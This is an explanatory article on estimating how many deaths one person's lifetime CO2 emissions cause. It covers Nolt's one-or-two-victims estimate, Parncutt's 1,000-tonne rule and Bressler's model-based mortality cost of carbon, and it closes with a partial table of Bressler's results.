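# How much harm one person's lifetime greenhouse emissions do, and whether a donation can cancel it

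## From one person's emissions to an expected harm

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide (CO2) to the air. The gas traps heat, much of it stays there for centuries, and the resulting warming kills people and destroys property. Nearly everyone alive contributes. Since about 2011, philosophers and economists have tried to estimate how much of this damage one person's lifetime emissions cause, measured in deaths, years of life or money. The estimates matter to people deciding what to do about their own emissions. They can buy carbon offsets, which pay somebody else to remove a tonne of greenhouse gas or avoid emitting one. The moral philosopher John Broome (2012) argues in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* that buying enough offsets fulfils the duty not to harm others. The same money could also go to climate campaigns, malaria charities or research on the safety of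 artificial intelligence, and donors defend those choices with estimates similar in form.

Nearly all the climate estimates come down to one multiplication:

expected harm of a lifetime = tonnes emitted in the lifetime × expected harm per tonne

The second factor, the expected harm per tonne, changes from year to year, because a tonne emitted in 1970 and a tonne emitted in 2040 enter the air under different conditions. The exact expected harm is therefore a sum over the years of a life, E = Σ eₜ × hₜ, where eₜ is the number of tonnes the person emits in year t and hₜ is the expected harm of one tonne emitted in that year. Hardly anyone computes this sum. *The mortality cost of carbon* (R. Daniel Bressler, 2021), for instance, treats a person's lifetime CO2 as if it were all emitted in 2020.

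The philosopher John Nolt made the first widely cited estimate in 2011, concluding that the average American's emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two future people. He was answering the claim, common in discussions of climate ethics, that one person's emissions are too small to make any difference. Kawall's reply, *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (2011), explains that Nolt hoped an explicit number would undermine the habit of playing down personal emissions.

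### How many tonnes in a lifetime

Published estimates of lifetime emissions per person in rich countries differ by more than a factor of two. Broome gives about 800 tonnes of CO2 for an average person born in a rich country in 1950. He took the figure from the climate scientist David Frame and warns that it indicates only the order of magnitude. In later work, Broome uses 560 tonnes for a typical European. Bressler gives 1,276 tonnes for an average American, 347 for an average person in the world and 127 for an average Indian.

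Part of this spread is real, since Americans burn more fuel than Europeans. The rest is bookkeeping.

Bressler's totals are the easiest to reconstruct. He multiplies a country's CO2 emissions per head in 2017 by its life expectancy at birth in the same year, which for an American means about 16 tonnes a year for about 79 years. This assumes the 2017 rate lasts for life, but the rate has since fallen. According to the *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, American fossil CO2 emissions (those from fuel and industry) fell from 5.93 billion tonnes in 2000 to 4.63 billion in 2024, while the population grew. Worldometer's *United States CO2 Emissions* divides the 2024 total by population to get 13.6 tonnes per head. With 13.6 in place of 16, Bressler's method gives roughly 1,070 tonnes over a lifetime.

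Other countries' emissions have changed far more within half a lifetime. According to EDGAR, British emissions halved between 1990 and 2024, while Chinese emissions rose more than fivefold. For a Chinese person born in 1990, multiplying either the 1990 rate or the present rate by eighty years would give a figure far from the true lifetime total.

Broome's lecture uses inconsistent figures for one person's emissions. It gives a lifetime total of 800 tonnes, which is 10 tonnes a year over eighty years. A few pages later, when he prices compensation for the harm, he supposes that his listener emits "perhaps twenty or thirty tonnes in a year", which would make 1,600 to 2,400 tonnes in a lifetime. The lower annual figure matches the average of 20 tonnes of CO2 per American that EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports from a university engineering class.

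EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet* (2026) for the world lists 39.96 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in 2025 and 8.18 billion people, or 4.9 tonnes each. EDGAR's fact sheet for the European Union lists 2.44 billion tonnes and 443 million people, or 5.5 tonnes each. The table also includes rates for all greenhouse gases. Those for the world and the United States come from AQAL Group's *Annual Emissions Report · 2025 edition*, which tabulates the Commission's data. The lifetime columns multiply the annual rates by eighty years.

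| | CO2 only, tonnes per person per year | Over 80 years | All greenhouse gases, tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person per year | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 4.9 | 390 | 6.6 | 530 |
| European Union | 5.5 | 440 | 7.2 | 580 |
| United States | 13.6 | 1,090 | 17.5 | 1,400 |

(The American CO2 rate and the European all-gas rate are for 2024, the others for 2025.)

The right-hand columns use CO2-equivalent, the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming as a given amount of another gas over a stated period, usually a hundred years. According to EDGAR, fossil CO2 made up 74.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, methane made up 17.9%, and nitrous oxide and industrial gases made up the rest. Counting all gases therefore gives a total about a third higher than counting fossil CO2 alone. Broome's figure of 560 tonnes for a European looks high if it covers only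 CO2, but about right if it covers all gases, or CO2 with some allowance for imported goods.

Whichever gases go into the tonnes must also go into the harm per tonne, and this is easy to get wrong. Bressler defines his harm per tonne for CO2-equivalent and then multiplies it by lifetime totals that contain only CO2. If his harm per tonne is right, his figure for the average American leaves out something like a quarter of the harm. (Only roughly, because methane disappears from the air within decades and the equivalence is loose.)

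The usual national figures are territorial. They assign the emissions from imported steel to the country that made it, as Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions per capita* (2026) explains. They also leave out deforestation and assign international flights and shipping to no country. In 2024 those two sectors emitted about 1.3 billion tonnes of CO2 by EDGAR's count, or 3.3% of the world total, so a frequent flyer's national average misses some of the emissions that set her apart. Land-use change is a larger omission. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of climate scientists' yearly accounts, projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for 2026 and 43.3 billion with land use included.

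Consumption accounting starts from the territorial total, subtracts the emissions embedded in exports and adds those embedded in imports. This raises the figure for Americans. Gigafact (2025) cites 5.64 billion tonnes for 2022, or about 17 tonnes per head, though some of the increase from 13.6 tonnes reflects a different dataset and year. The adjustment hardly matters for Australians. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, notes that Australia has alternated between net exporter and net importer of emissions during his lifetime, and he uses the territorial average as a fair guide. Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026) begins in 1990 because earlier trade records are too limited, so nobody can give a full consumption total for Broome's person born in 1950.

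A person could not choose to avoid all of the average footprint, even if the average were exact. Gutowski, the professor who taught the class in EPOnline's report, describes a floor below which no American's footprint drops, whatever their income, because even homeless people and monks have a share of the emissions from police, roads and courts.

### Tonnes of carbon and tonnes of CO2

Climate scientists often measure CO2 emissions by the mass of the carbon alone. A carbon atom has a mass of about 12 units and each of the two oxygen atoms about 16, so a CO2 molecule has a mass of about 44. Burning one tonne of carbon therefore produces 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of CO2. The Global Carbon Project recommends a factor of 3.664, which is based on more exact atomic masses. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) gives emissions per person in tonnes of carbon. In that unit, the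 world average of 4.9 tonnes of CO2 is 1.3 tonnes.

People often confuse tonnes of carbon with tonnes of CO2. Bressler calculates that 4,434 tonnes of CO2, the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans, cause one expected death. An article on a carbon-market website, *3 Americans produce enough carbon to kill one person annually*, reports this as 4,434 tonnes "of carbon". That would be 16,250 tonnes of CO2, or the lifetime emissions of nearly thirteen Americans per death, which would make the harm per tonne little more than a quarter of Bressler's figure. Economists' terminology adds to the confusion, because the "social cost of carbon" is normally a price per tonne of CO2.

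### From tonnes to a temperature

Warming is nearly proportional to the total CO2 that humanity has ever emitted, because several effects roughly cancel over the relevant range. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but as emissions accumulate, the land and oceans absorb a smaller share of the CO2, and the oceans also take up less of the heat. Cullity quotes the 2013 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which calls long-term warming and total CO2 emissions "approximately linearly related".

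The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a central value of 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The central value equals 1.65 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon.

The carbon budgets that CSIRO reports provide a rough check on the IPCC's value. The world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or another 1,035 billion tonnes for the same chance of staying below 2 °C. The extra half degree therefore corresponds to 885 billion tonnes, or 0.56 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. This is somewhat above the IPCC's value, as expected, because the budgets leave room for warming from methane and the other gases.

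Warming of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes is 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C per tonne. At that rate, Broome's figure of 800 tonnes for one lifetime warms the planet by 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ °C, or 0.36 billionths of a degree, with a likely range from 0.2 to 0.5 billionths. Broome's own estimate is about half a billionth. The lifetime emissions of Bressler's American cause 0.57 billionths of a degree of warming, and those of Broome's European cause 0.25. A person would have to emit about 2,200 tonnes to cause one billionth.

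A warming of a third of a billionth of a degree is too small for any instrument to detect, but it reaches all 8.2 billion people. Added up, it comes to about 3 person-degrees, as if three people each had to live in a climate one degree warmer, and it outlasts the person who caused it by centuries. This sum shows why the total harm need not be tiny, but it doesn't measure that harm, because heat does not harm people in strict proportion to degrees.

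### Expected, average and marginal harm

The step from temperature to harm is much less straightforward. Nobody can trace a particular death in 2080 to a particular tonne of CO2, and the same tonne might do nothing or might push a storm into a city. The estimates therefore use expected harm, which is the sum of an act's possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. An act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths, even though it will kill either 100 people or nobody. Cullity compares emitting to dumping toxic waste near a town when the waste will probably not reach the water supply. The dumping can be wrong even if everybody stays healthy, and expected harm measures how much risk the dumper imposed.

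There are two common ways to estimate the harm from one person's emissions. The first, the average share, divides total harm among emitters in proportion to what they emit. Cullity writes it as E = H × P, where H is all the harm that global emissions during a person's lifetime will ever produce and P is that person's fraction of those emissions. The second, the marginal harm of a tonne, is the difference in expected harm between a world with one more tonne of emissions and the same world without it.

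A person's average share of the harm equals the difference her emissions make only if harm is proportional to emissions. Suppose 1,000 people emit one tonne each, and the number of deaths is the square of total tonnes divided by 10,000. Then 1,000 tonnes cause 100 deaths, and each person's average share is 0.1. If one person stops emitting, the remaining 999 tonnes cause 99.8 deaths, so her tonne made a difference of 0.2, twice her average share. If deaths instead rose with the square root of emissions, reaching the same 100 at 1,000 tonnes, her tonne would make a difference of only 0.05.

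Cullity uses the average share because his emissions are just as likely as anyone else's to trigger a harmful process. That is true of everyone in the example, and it shows that their expected harms are equal, but not that those harms add up to the total. A thousand marginal harms of 0.2 deaths add up to 200 deaths when only 100 people die, so marginal harms can't be used to divide up the blame. The marginal figure is still the relevant one for deciding whether to take a flight or buy an offset, because only it measures what the decision changes.

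The marginal harm is also harder to find than the average share, which can be calculated from a total and a fraction. Finding the marginal harm requires knowing the slope of the curve at the point the world has reached, which depends on other people's emissions. If the 1,000 people in the example had together emitted 500 tonnes, one tonne more or less would have changed the death toll by 0.1 instead of 0.2. Bressler's models of deaths from heat and cold curve upward in the same way, so the harm he assigns to a tonne emitted in 2020 depends on how much everyone else emits for the rest of the century.

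## Dividing the total harm among emitters

Nolt reached his figure of one or two victims per American by calculating an average share.

### Nolt's one or two people

Nolt began by dividing American greenhouse gas emissions by the American population, according to Anton Eriksson's write-up of a reading group at the University of Sheffield. This gave a lifetime total of 1,840 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Richard Parncutt quotes this figure in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (2019) and equates it with burning 500 tonnes of carbon. Nolt's American is born in 1960 and the count runs to 2040, so the average is 23 tonnes a year. This is about a third above the present American rate of 17.5 tonnes, which is plausible for someone who spent half her life in the twentieth century.

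Kawall gives Nolt's figure as a share, one two-billionth of all the greenhouse gases contributing to climate change by 2040. This implies a world total of 1,840 tonnes times two billion, or about 3.7 trillion tonnes of CO2-equivalent (a trillion tonnes of carbon).

Finally, Nolt supposes that climate change will bring suffering or death to two billion people over the next thousand years. A two-billionth of that harm is the suffering or death of one person. If there are four billion victims, the same share is two people.

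Nolt assumes the figures of two and four billion victims rather than calculating them, so his result is only as reliable as that assumption. The same American would be responsible for harming the equivalent of a tenth of a person if there were 200 million victims, and five people if there were ten billion.

Nolt's victims include people who suffer seriously but survive, so the result isn't a number of deaths. If one victim in ten dies, the average American causes between 0.1 and 0.2 deaths. The calculation also counts emissions only until 2040 but harm over a thousand years, and people will presumably keep emitting for some of that time. The division is valid only if the two billion people are victims of gases emitted by 2040, not of later emissions.

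In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, the philosopher Avram Hiller calculates that if Nolt is right, each kilogram of CO2-equivalent causes an expected 0.43 person-hours of serious harm. A 25-mile Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car emits 14.1 kg, so it would cause about six expected person-hours of serious harm, which Hiller compares to ruining a person's afternoon.

As a check, multiplying 0.43 hours per kilogram by 1,840 tonnes gives about 790,000 hours of harm, or 90 years. Hiller takes a life to be 25,000 days, so this is 1.3 lives, which is within Nolt's range of one to two. This result holds only if every victim loses an entire life, or suffers seriously through every hour of one. If a victim instead dies ten years early, the ruined afternoon becomes about an hour of harm.

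### The replies to Nolt

The journal *Ethics, Policy and Environment* printed eight short replies to Nolt in the same issue. In one, Kawall objects to the final multiplication, asking whether responsibility for a two-billionth of the suffering of two billion people is always as bad as responsibility for the suffering of one. Suppose someone must choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and spreading the same dose over two billion people, who would each swallow a harmless trace. Nolt's arithmetic seems to make the two options equally bad, but poisoning the one person is plainly worse.

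The example is convincing, but it depends on nobody else handing out poison. Kawall concedes in a note that the analogy is imperfect because billions of other people are emitting too.

Adding the other poisoners changes the result. Suppose two billion of them each spread one dose evenly over the same two billion people, so that everybody swallows a full dose in total. If people's tolerances range evenly from zero to two doses, half of them die, which is a billion deaths, or half a death per poisoner. If one poisoner had stayed at home, everybody would have swallowed a two-billionth of a dose less, which would have saved anyone whose tolerance lay between the two amounts. The expected number of such people is one half, so each poisoner's expected harm is half a death, even though he gave no victim more than a trace.

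So Kawall is right that Nolt needs more than multiplication. Nolt must also assume that a small addition to total emissions raises the expected number of victims in proportion. On that assumption, a tiny part in everyone's suffering can amount to a small chance of ruining one person's life. Hiller offers this as another way to describe the Sunday drive, putting the chance at 1 in 100,000.

Kawall also argues that a person may have to sacrifice a great deal to stop emitting. Nolt's American turns 50 in 2010, already responsible for more than half a victim. If she now tries to live with almost no emissions, she may lose her job and her health insurance, and suffer as much as the person she spares. This argument doesn't change how much harm her emissions do. It also doesn't apply to cuts that require little sacrifice, and Kawall agrees that many Americans could make significant cuts and live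 better for it. He worries that Nolt's number encourages people to focus on avoiding personal blame when they would do more good through political action.

Kawall then suggests, following Nolt's approach, that a couple could do far more by having one fewer child. If each descendant has one child, this prevents a line of forty people over the thousand years, along with all their emissions. But those forty people would also have their own shares, so attributing their emissions to an ancestor as well counts the same tonnes repeatedly, and the shares no longer add up to the total. Kawall's figure estimates the effect of a decision, which is legitimate, but it would also require forecasting what people will emit in 2500.

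Hartzell, in *Responsibility for Emissions* (2011), calls Nolt's analysis "helpful, albeit rough". That is fair, though some parts are much rougher than others. Better emissions data might change the answer by a third. Uncertainty about the number of victims, which emissions data can't reduce, could easily change it by a factor of ten.

In his reply, Robin Attfield questioned applying the ordinary concept of harm to climate change so quickly. Usually an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Over a thousand years this comparison fails, because different energy policies lead different couples to meet and have different children. A person who starves in 2400 might never have existed if emissions had been lower, so the emissions did not make her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

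Nolt's count can stand even if emissions change which people are born, because a world with two billion ruined lives is worse than an equally populous world without them, whoever the people are. But most people who will live in the next thousand years are not yet born, and Nolt could no longer say that an American harmed many of them in the usual sense. This problem does not arise for victims who are already alive.

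The Sheffield readers objected that dividing by population hides the difference between Americans with huge footprints and those with small ones. This is easy to fix, because Nolt's figures imply one victim for every 920 to 1,840 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and anyone can divide their own lifetime emissions by that amount. Eriksson also reports the group's view that any figure for total harm would be a very crude approximation, a problem that has no such easy fix.

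### The 1,000-tonne rule

Parncutt, a musicologist at the University of Graz, estimated how much carbon humanity has to burn to kill one person. He reasoned that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by about 2 °C, which causes about a billion premature deaths over the following one or two centuries. That is about one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon.

The temperature step is sound enough. Parncutt cites a range of 1 to 2 °C per trillion tonnes and uses the top of it. At the IPCC's later central value of 1.65 °C, reaching 2 °C would take 1.2 trillion tonnes, which would make this a 1,200-tonne rule. Counting the warming from methane and other gases would lower that number.

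The estimate of a billion deaths has no comparable support. Parncutt starts from his estimate that ten million people a year die of causes connected with poverty. He considers it reasonable to assume that warming will double this rate for a century, which would add a billion deaths. He also gets a billion from a 50% increase lasting two centuries, and from a million extra deaths a year lasting ten centuries. These calculations don't corroborate one another, because he picked each rate and duration himself, and other equally defensible picks would give 200 million or four billion. Parncutt also notes that the rate of poverty deaths has been falling for decades, and doubling a lower rate would add fewer deaths.

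Parncutt then puts bounds on the estimate. In his likely best case, warming raises poverty deaths by 30% for a century, which gives 300 million deaths. For the worst case, he lists possible disasters, including crop failure in Africa, the loss of glaciers that supply drinking water, new pandemics and nuclear war. He supposes that one or more of them could each kill ten million people a year for a century, and settles on three billion deaths. A billion is midway between the two totals on a logarithmic scale. He draws a bell curve around it on that scale, with a two-thirds probability that the toll is between 300 million and three billion and a 95% probability that it is between 100 million and ten billion.

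These probabilities don't come from data either. Parncutt calls the distribution "no more than an educated guess". He also calls the midpoint an expected value, but on the curve he draws it is the median. The curve has a long upper tail, and outcomes of five or eight billion deaths raise the mean to somewhere between 1.5 and 2 billion. Expected harm is a mean, so his assumptions imply one expected death per 500 to 700 tonnes. But the inputs are too uncertain to justify replacing his figure with this one.

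Parncutt defends guessing by arguing that counts built up cause by cause from past experience can be reliable and still miss most of what matters, because they leave out wars, mass displacement and collapsing ecosystems. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. A century at that rate would bring 25 million deaths, a fortieth of Parncutt's toll. The projection does omit deaths from the causes he lists, but they would have to make up nearly all of the gap between 25 million and a billion, and their omission doesn't show how many there will be.

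Expressed in CO2, the rule is one death per 3,670 tonnes. By that rule, the 1,276 tonnes that Bressler attributes to an average American over a lifetime cause 0.35 deaths. Joshua Pearce, who later wrote about the rule with Parncutt, told Western University that the true number is probably between 0.1 and 10 deaths per 1,000 tons of carbon. The table applies the rule, Parncutt's two-thirds range and Pearce's wider range to the lifetime totals from Bressler and Broome.

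| | Lifetime CO2, tonnes | Deaths under the rule | Parncutt's two-thirds range | Pearce's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 1,276 | 0.35 | 0.12 to 1.2 | 0.03 to 3.5 |
| Broome's person in a rich country | 800 | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.7 | 0.02 to 2.2 |
| World average | 347 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.9 |
| Average Indian | 127 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.3 |

Pearce's range for one American runs from a small risk of killing anybody to several deaths. The estimates for the American and the Indian differ by a factor of ten, which is less than the uncertainty in either. Their ratio is still much more certain than either estimate, because any error in the figure of a billion deaths changes both by the same factor.

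### The claim that other studies agree

Pearce and Parncutt (2023) argue in *Quantifying Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* that several studies are consistent with the rule. Western University, where Pearce is an engineer, announced that the peer-reviewed literature had "converged" on it. The main evidence is Nolt's estimate, Bressler's model and research on the temperature range in which people have mostly lived.

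Nolt's estimate cannot confirm Parncutt's assumption of a billion deaths. Nolt's figures imply the same trillion tonnes of carbon as Parncutt's, and he assumes two billion victims, so the two results had to be close. The estimates also aren't independent, because Parncutt's 2019 article cites Nolt's figure of one or two victims to argue that a toll of this size is plausible.

Bressler's figure of one death per 4,434 tonnes of CO2, or one per 1,210 tonnes of carbon, is close to the rule's. IFLScience reports it as 0.29 deaths for an American's lifetime emissions, compared with 0.35 under the rule. But Bressler counts only deaths from temperature, while the rule is supposed to cover hunger, disease, war and floods as well. Pearce and Parncutt think these other causes may together kill more people than heat does. If they are right, a full count on Bressler's basis would be more than twice his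 figure, and the two estimates would no longer agree.

Xu and colleagues found that each further degree of warming would leave about a billion people outside the human temperature niche, the range of climates humans have historically occupied, unless they migrate. Under a related definition by Lenton and colleagues, 2 °C of warming would leave roughly two billion people outside it. Pearce and Parncutt reach a billion deaths by assuming that warming eventually kills half of those two billion. If it killed one in twenty, the toll would be 100 million. Pearce and Parncutt also mention that many Canadians already live outside the niche without dying of it in large numbers.

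The University of Graz (2023) lists more than 180 news reports about the paper in over 32 countries within a month. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, read out the figure of a billion deaths in a BBC interview and presented it as typical of climate science.

The climate writer Mark Lynas (2023), who has given evidence in court for Extinction Rebellion activists, traced the figure of a billion deaths at 2 °C back to Parncutt's 2019 article. He found that the article lists many real climate impacts but cites no evidence for a death toll from any of them. He concluded that a formula with two guesses as inputs can only produce another guess. He had never come across the figure in more than two decades of writing about climate science, and the IPCC's reports contain no such figure. Lynas also points out that the article appeared in a psychology journal, with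 reviewers from educational research and soil science, but admits that this is arguably ad hominem. The missing evidence is the objection that matters, and Parncutt's own description of his method supports it. The figure was later repeated without the 2019 article's caveats, and the 2023 abstract states flatly that richer people "will be responsible for killing roughly 1 billion mainly poorer humans" if warming reaches 2 °C.

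climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), written by the geographer David Armstrong McKay, examines a similar claim, that British actuaries predicted four billion deaths at 3 °C. The actuaries' report had labelled the number as illustrative. Armstrong McKay looks at several other forecasts of billions of deaths as well and finds expert guesses behind them, with no empirical analysis. He knows of few attempts to do better, partly because anyone who tried would have to predict how economies and governments respond to the warming. He doesn't rule out mass deaths, however. The lack of evidence for a billion is no evidence for a small number.

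Pearce and Parncutt nevertheless base firm proposals on the rule. They would close any industry that kills more people than it employs, and print on airline tickets how many days the flight takes from a future person's life. With a hundredfold uncertainty, the first proposal is workable for very few industries and the second for hardly any flights.

### From a share to one more tonne

Even with such poor estimates of the total harm, dividing it among emitters shows that a tiny share of an enormous harm can still matter. Hiller quotes the philosopher James Garvey, who compares his own 4 tonnes of CO2 a year with the world's 28.4 billion and finds his part of the harm too "teeny" to motivate him. Under the 1,000-tonne rule, each year's 4 tonnes carry about a 1 in 900 chance of killing someone. If the rule overstates the harm tenfold, the chance is 1 in 9,000, which most people would still think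 worth avoiding if the victim lived next door.

Using the same average to decide about a particular flight is riskier, because the decision depends on marginal harm. Hiller knows that average and marginal harm can differ, but he uses one to estimate the other. He argues that because nobody knows where the thresholds for serious damage lie, expected harm should rise almost in a straight line. Uncertainty does smooth out sudden steps, but if harm accelerates with warming, expected harm will usually accelerate too, and the average will then understate marginal harm. Hiller also accepts that the average would overstate marginal harm if catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, because another tonne would then add little.

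Parncutt's figures imply that deaths rise faster than emissions. He suggests that if warming had stopped at 1 °C, it would still kill about a million people a year for a century, or 100 million in all. If each trillion tonnes of carbon causes 2 °C of warming, the first degree takes half a trillion tonnes, which is one death per 5,000 tonnes. The second degree takes another half trillion and accounts for the remaining 900 million deaths, or one per 560 tonnes. Pearce and Parncutt estimate that humanity had burned about 0.6 trillion tonnes before 2022, so a tonne burned today contributes to the second degree. Applying the average of one death per 1,000 tonnes to it understates the harm by nearly half, even if the total of a billion deaths is exactly right.

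## Simulating the deaths caused by one more tonne

Computer models that simulate the climate and the population together can estimate the harm of one more tonne without starting from an average. The modeller runs the model twice, the second time with a little extra CO2, and compares the number of deaths.

### Running a model twice

The usual tool is an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links emissions, temperature, the economy and damage. The first run, the baseline, projects all of these year by year. For the second run, the modeller adds a pulse of CO2 in a single year and leaves everything else alone. The extra gas makes each later year very slightly warmer, which slightly changes the number of people who die. Subtracting one run from the other and dividing by the size of the pulse gives the mortality cost of carbon (MCC), the expected number of extra deaths from emitting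 one more tonne of CO2 in a given year:

MCC = (1/P) × Σ (deaths with the pulse − baseline deaths)

P is the size of the pulse in tonnes, and the sum runs over every year and every country in the model.

Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, illustrates the method with a pulse of 10 million tonnes of CO2, about what two and a half American coal-fired power plants emit in a year. The pulse causes 1,370 extra deaths by 2300, or 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ per tonne. This is a marginal harm, because 10 million tonnes is a tiny fraction of the 40 billion the world emits each year. Bressler repeats the comparison 10,000 times with different assumptions about emissions, population, economic growth, the climate and mortality, and takes the mean as the expected harm.

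For a small pulse, the formula simplifies to a product of three factors, added up over the years:

MCC = Σₜ s(Tₜ) × wₜ × Dₜ

Here s(Tₜ) is how much one more degree would raise the death rate at year t's temperature, wₜ is the warming in year t from one tonne emitted at the start, and Dₜ is the number of people who would die that year anyway.

An extra death in these models is one that happens earlier than it would have without the pulse. A death that comes six months early counts the same as one that comes fifty years early.

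### The 2021 estimate

In 2021 Bressler started from DICE, a well-known integrated assessment model by the economist William Nordhaus. In its 2016 version, warming affects people through a single equation that lowers economic output as the temperature rises. Bressler read the main studies behind that equation and concluded that deaths made up less than 5% of the damage. He therefore added a population that responds to the climate:

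Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ × [1 + bₜ − dₜ × (1 + δ(Tₜ))]

L is the number of people alive, b and d are the United Nations' projected birth and death rates, and δ(T) is the fraction by which T degrees of warming raises the death rate.

The hardest part is estimating δ. Bressler looked through 100 studies for worldwide projections that covered as many causes of death as possible and allowed for people adapting to heat. None met all his criteria, so he used the three that came closest: a 2014 WHO report, the 2019 version of Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*, and a 2017 article in *The Lancet Planetary Health* by the epidemiologist Antonio Gasparrini and colleagues. The WHO's projection of temperature-related deaths counted only deaths from heat, not the lives that milder winters save. Gasparrini's team covered mostly richer regions, with about 40% of the world's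 people, and didn't allow for adaptation. Bressler weighted the three studies equally and fitted a quadratic curve to their central projections, because a straight line fitted poorly.

Annual deaths from climate change stay low until warming reaches about 2 °C, when they number around 100,000, and then rise steeply. In DICE's baseline scenario, warming reaches 4.1 °C by 2100, which raises that year's death rate by 3.8% and causes 4.6 million extra deaths.

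On that path, a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 causes 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ deaths by 2100. This is Bressler's figure of one death per 4,434 tonnes, or 0.29 deaths from the lifetime emissions of his average American. Most of the deaths come late in the century. Of the 226 deaths from a million tonnes, 5 occur between 2046 and 2050, and 40 occur in the century's last five years.

Bressler also ran the model on the emissions path that is optimal in the model once deaths are counted. On that path, the world stops emitting CO2 by 2050 and warming reaches only 2.4 °C by 2100. The harm per tonne drops by 53%, to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ deaths, or one death per 9,318 tonnes. The same American's lifetime emissions would cause 0.14 deaths.

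### A problem with the 2021 arithmetic

The formula is simple enough to work by hand for the last five years of the century, and the published numbers don't fit together.

If 4.6 million extra deaths raise the death rate by 3.8%, about 121 million people would die each year anyway. A quadratic curve that gives 3.8% at 4.1 °C and almost nothing at 2 °C rises by about 2.5 percentage points per degree at 4 °C. One more degree would therefore kill about 3 million more people a year. By the IPCC's central estimate, a million tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by 0.45 millionths of a degree. That much warming would cause 1.4 deaths a year, or 7 in five years, whereas Bressler reports 40.

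The warming per tonne in DICE's climate module seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, although Bressler has since noted that DICE overestimates long-run warming. Reaching 40 deaths would require about 2.6 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. At that rate, eighty years of emissions at the present 40 billion tonnes a year would add more than 8 °C, while DICE's baseline reaches only 4.1 °C in total.

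The totals have a similar problem. Moving from the baseline to the low path saves 74 million lives and avoids 1.7 °C of warming, which at the IPCC's value means about 3,800 billion fewer tonnes of CO2. That is one life per 51,000 tonnes, whereas the marginal figures for the two paths are one per 4,434 and one per 9,318. Tonnes emitted late in the century cause fewer deaths before 2100 because less time remains, but this can explain only part of the difference.

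The 2021 figure looks several times too high for its own mortality curve. A figure consistent with the curve would be about one death per 20,000 tonnes by 2100, or 0.06 deaths from the average American's lifetime emissions. DICE advances in five-year steps, so a pulse entered as one tonne a year would add five tonnes. Such an error would be about the right size to explain the discrepancy, but this is only a guess.

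### Why the range goes below zero

Bressler's published range for the baseline path runs from −1.71 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.78 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne. For the average American, this means anything from saving 0.22 lives to causing 0.87 deaths. (If the central figure is too high, both ends are probably too far from zero as well.)

The low end is negative because warming also makes winters milder, which prevents deaths from cold, mainly in cooler countries. At that end of the projections, the deaths prevented outnumber the deaths added by heat. The calculation includes only deaths from temperature, so a negative figure doesn't mean that emissions are good for people overall.

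The range isn't a confidence interval either, because Bressler had to combine the Climate Impact Lab's 10th and 90th percentiles, Gasparrini's 2.5th and 97.5th, and WHO estimates labelled only "lowest" and "highest". The range also covers only uncertainty about how deaths respond to temperature, since emissions, economic growth and the climate's response each follow a single path in DICE.

The central figure also omits deaths from floods, hunger, disease and war. The WHO report included projections for hunger and several diseases, but Bressler used only those for heat deaths, so that readers would know exactly what the number included. He thinks the omissions probably make the figure too low.

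Including deaths from disease may not change the deaths per tonne much. In *Estimates of country level temperature-related mortality damage functions*, Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021) compared the WHO's projected deaths from diarrhoea, malaria and dengue in 2030 and 2050 with deaths from heat and cold, and found the disease deaths small by comparison. Deaths from air pollution are also left out, but modellers can now begin to include them. *Meteorologically Driven Changes in Future Global Air Quality* (2026) relates each country's deaths from ozone and fine particles to global temperature and projects them to 2300. War and famine are much harder to model, and these studies don't show whether they would add 10% to the deaths per tonne or multiply them by ten.

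### The 2025 estimate

Bressler's January 2025 paper replaces nearly every part of the earlier model. It covers 184 countries instead of treating the world as one region, and it counts deaths to 2300 instead of 2100. It uses a newer climate model, and its emission paths come from projections that rely partly on expert judgement. Median warming in those projections is just over 2 °C by 2100, and the 4.1 °C in DICE is above their 95th percentile.

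Bressler gives two results, depending on whether people become better protected from heat as they grow richer. If they do, a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2025 causes 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ deaths, or one death per 7,309 tonnes, which is the lifetime emissions of 5.7 average Americans. If people stay as vulnerable as they are now, a tonne causes 3.93 × 10⁻⁴ deaths, or one death per 2,542 tonnes, the lifetime emissions of two average Americans.

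| | Deaths counted until | Deaths per tonne of CO2 | Tonnes of CO2 per death | Deaths from 1,276 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 4.1 °C path | 2100 | 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,434 | 0.29 |
| 2021, 2.4 °C path | 2100 | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,318 | 0.14 |
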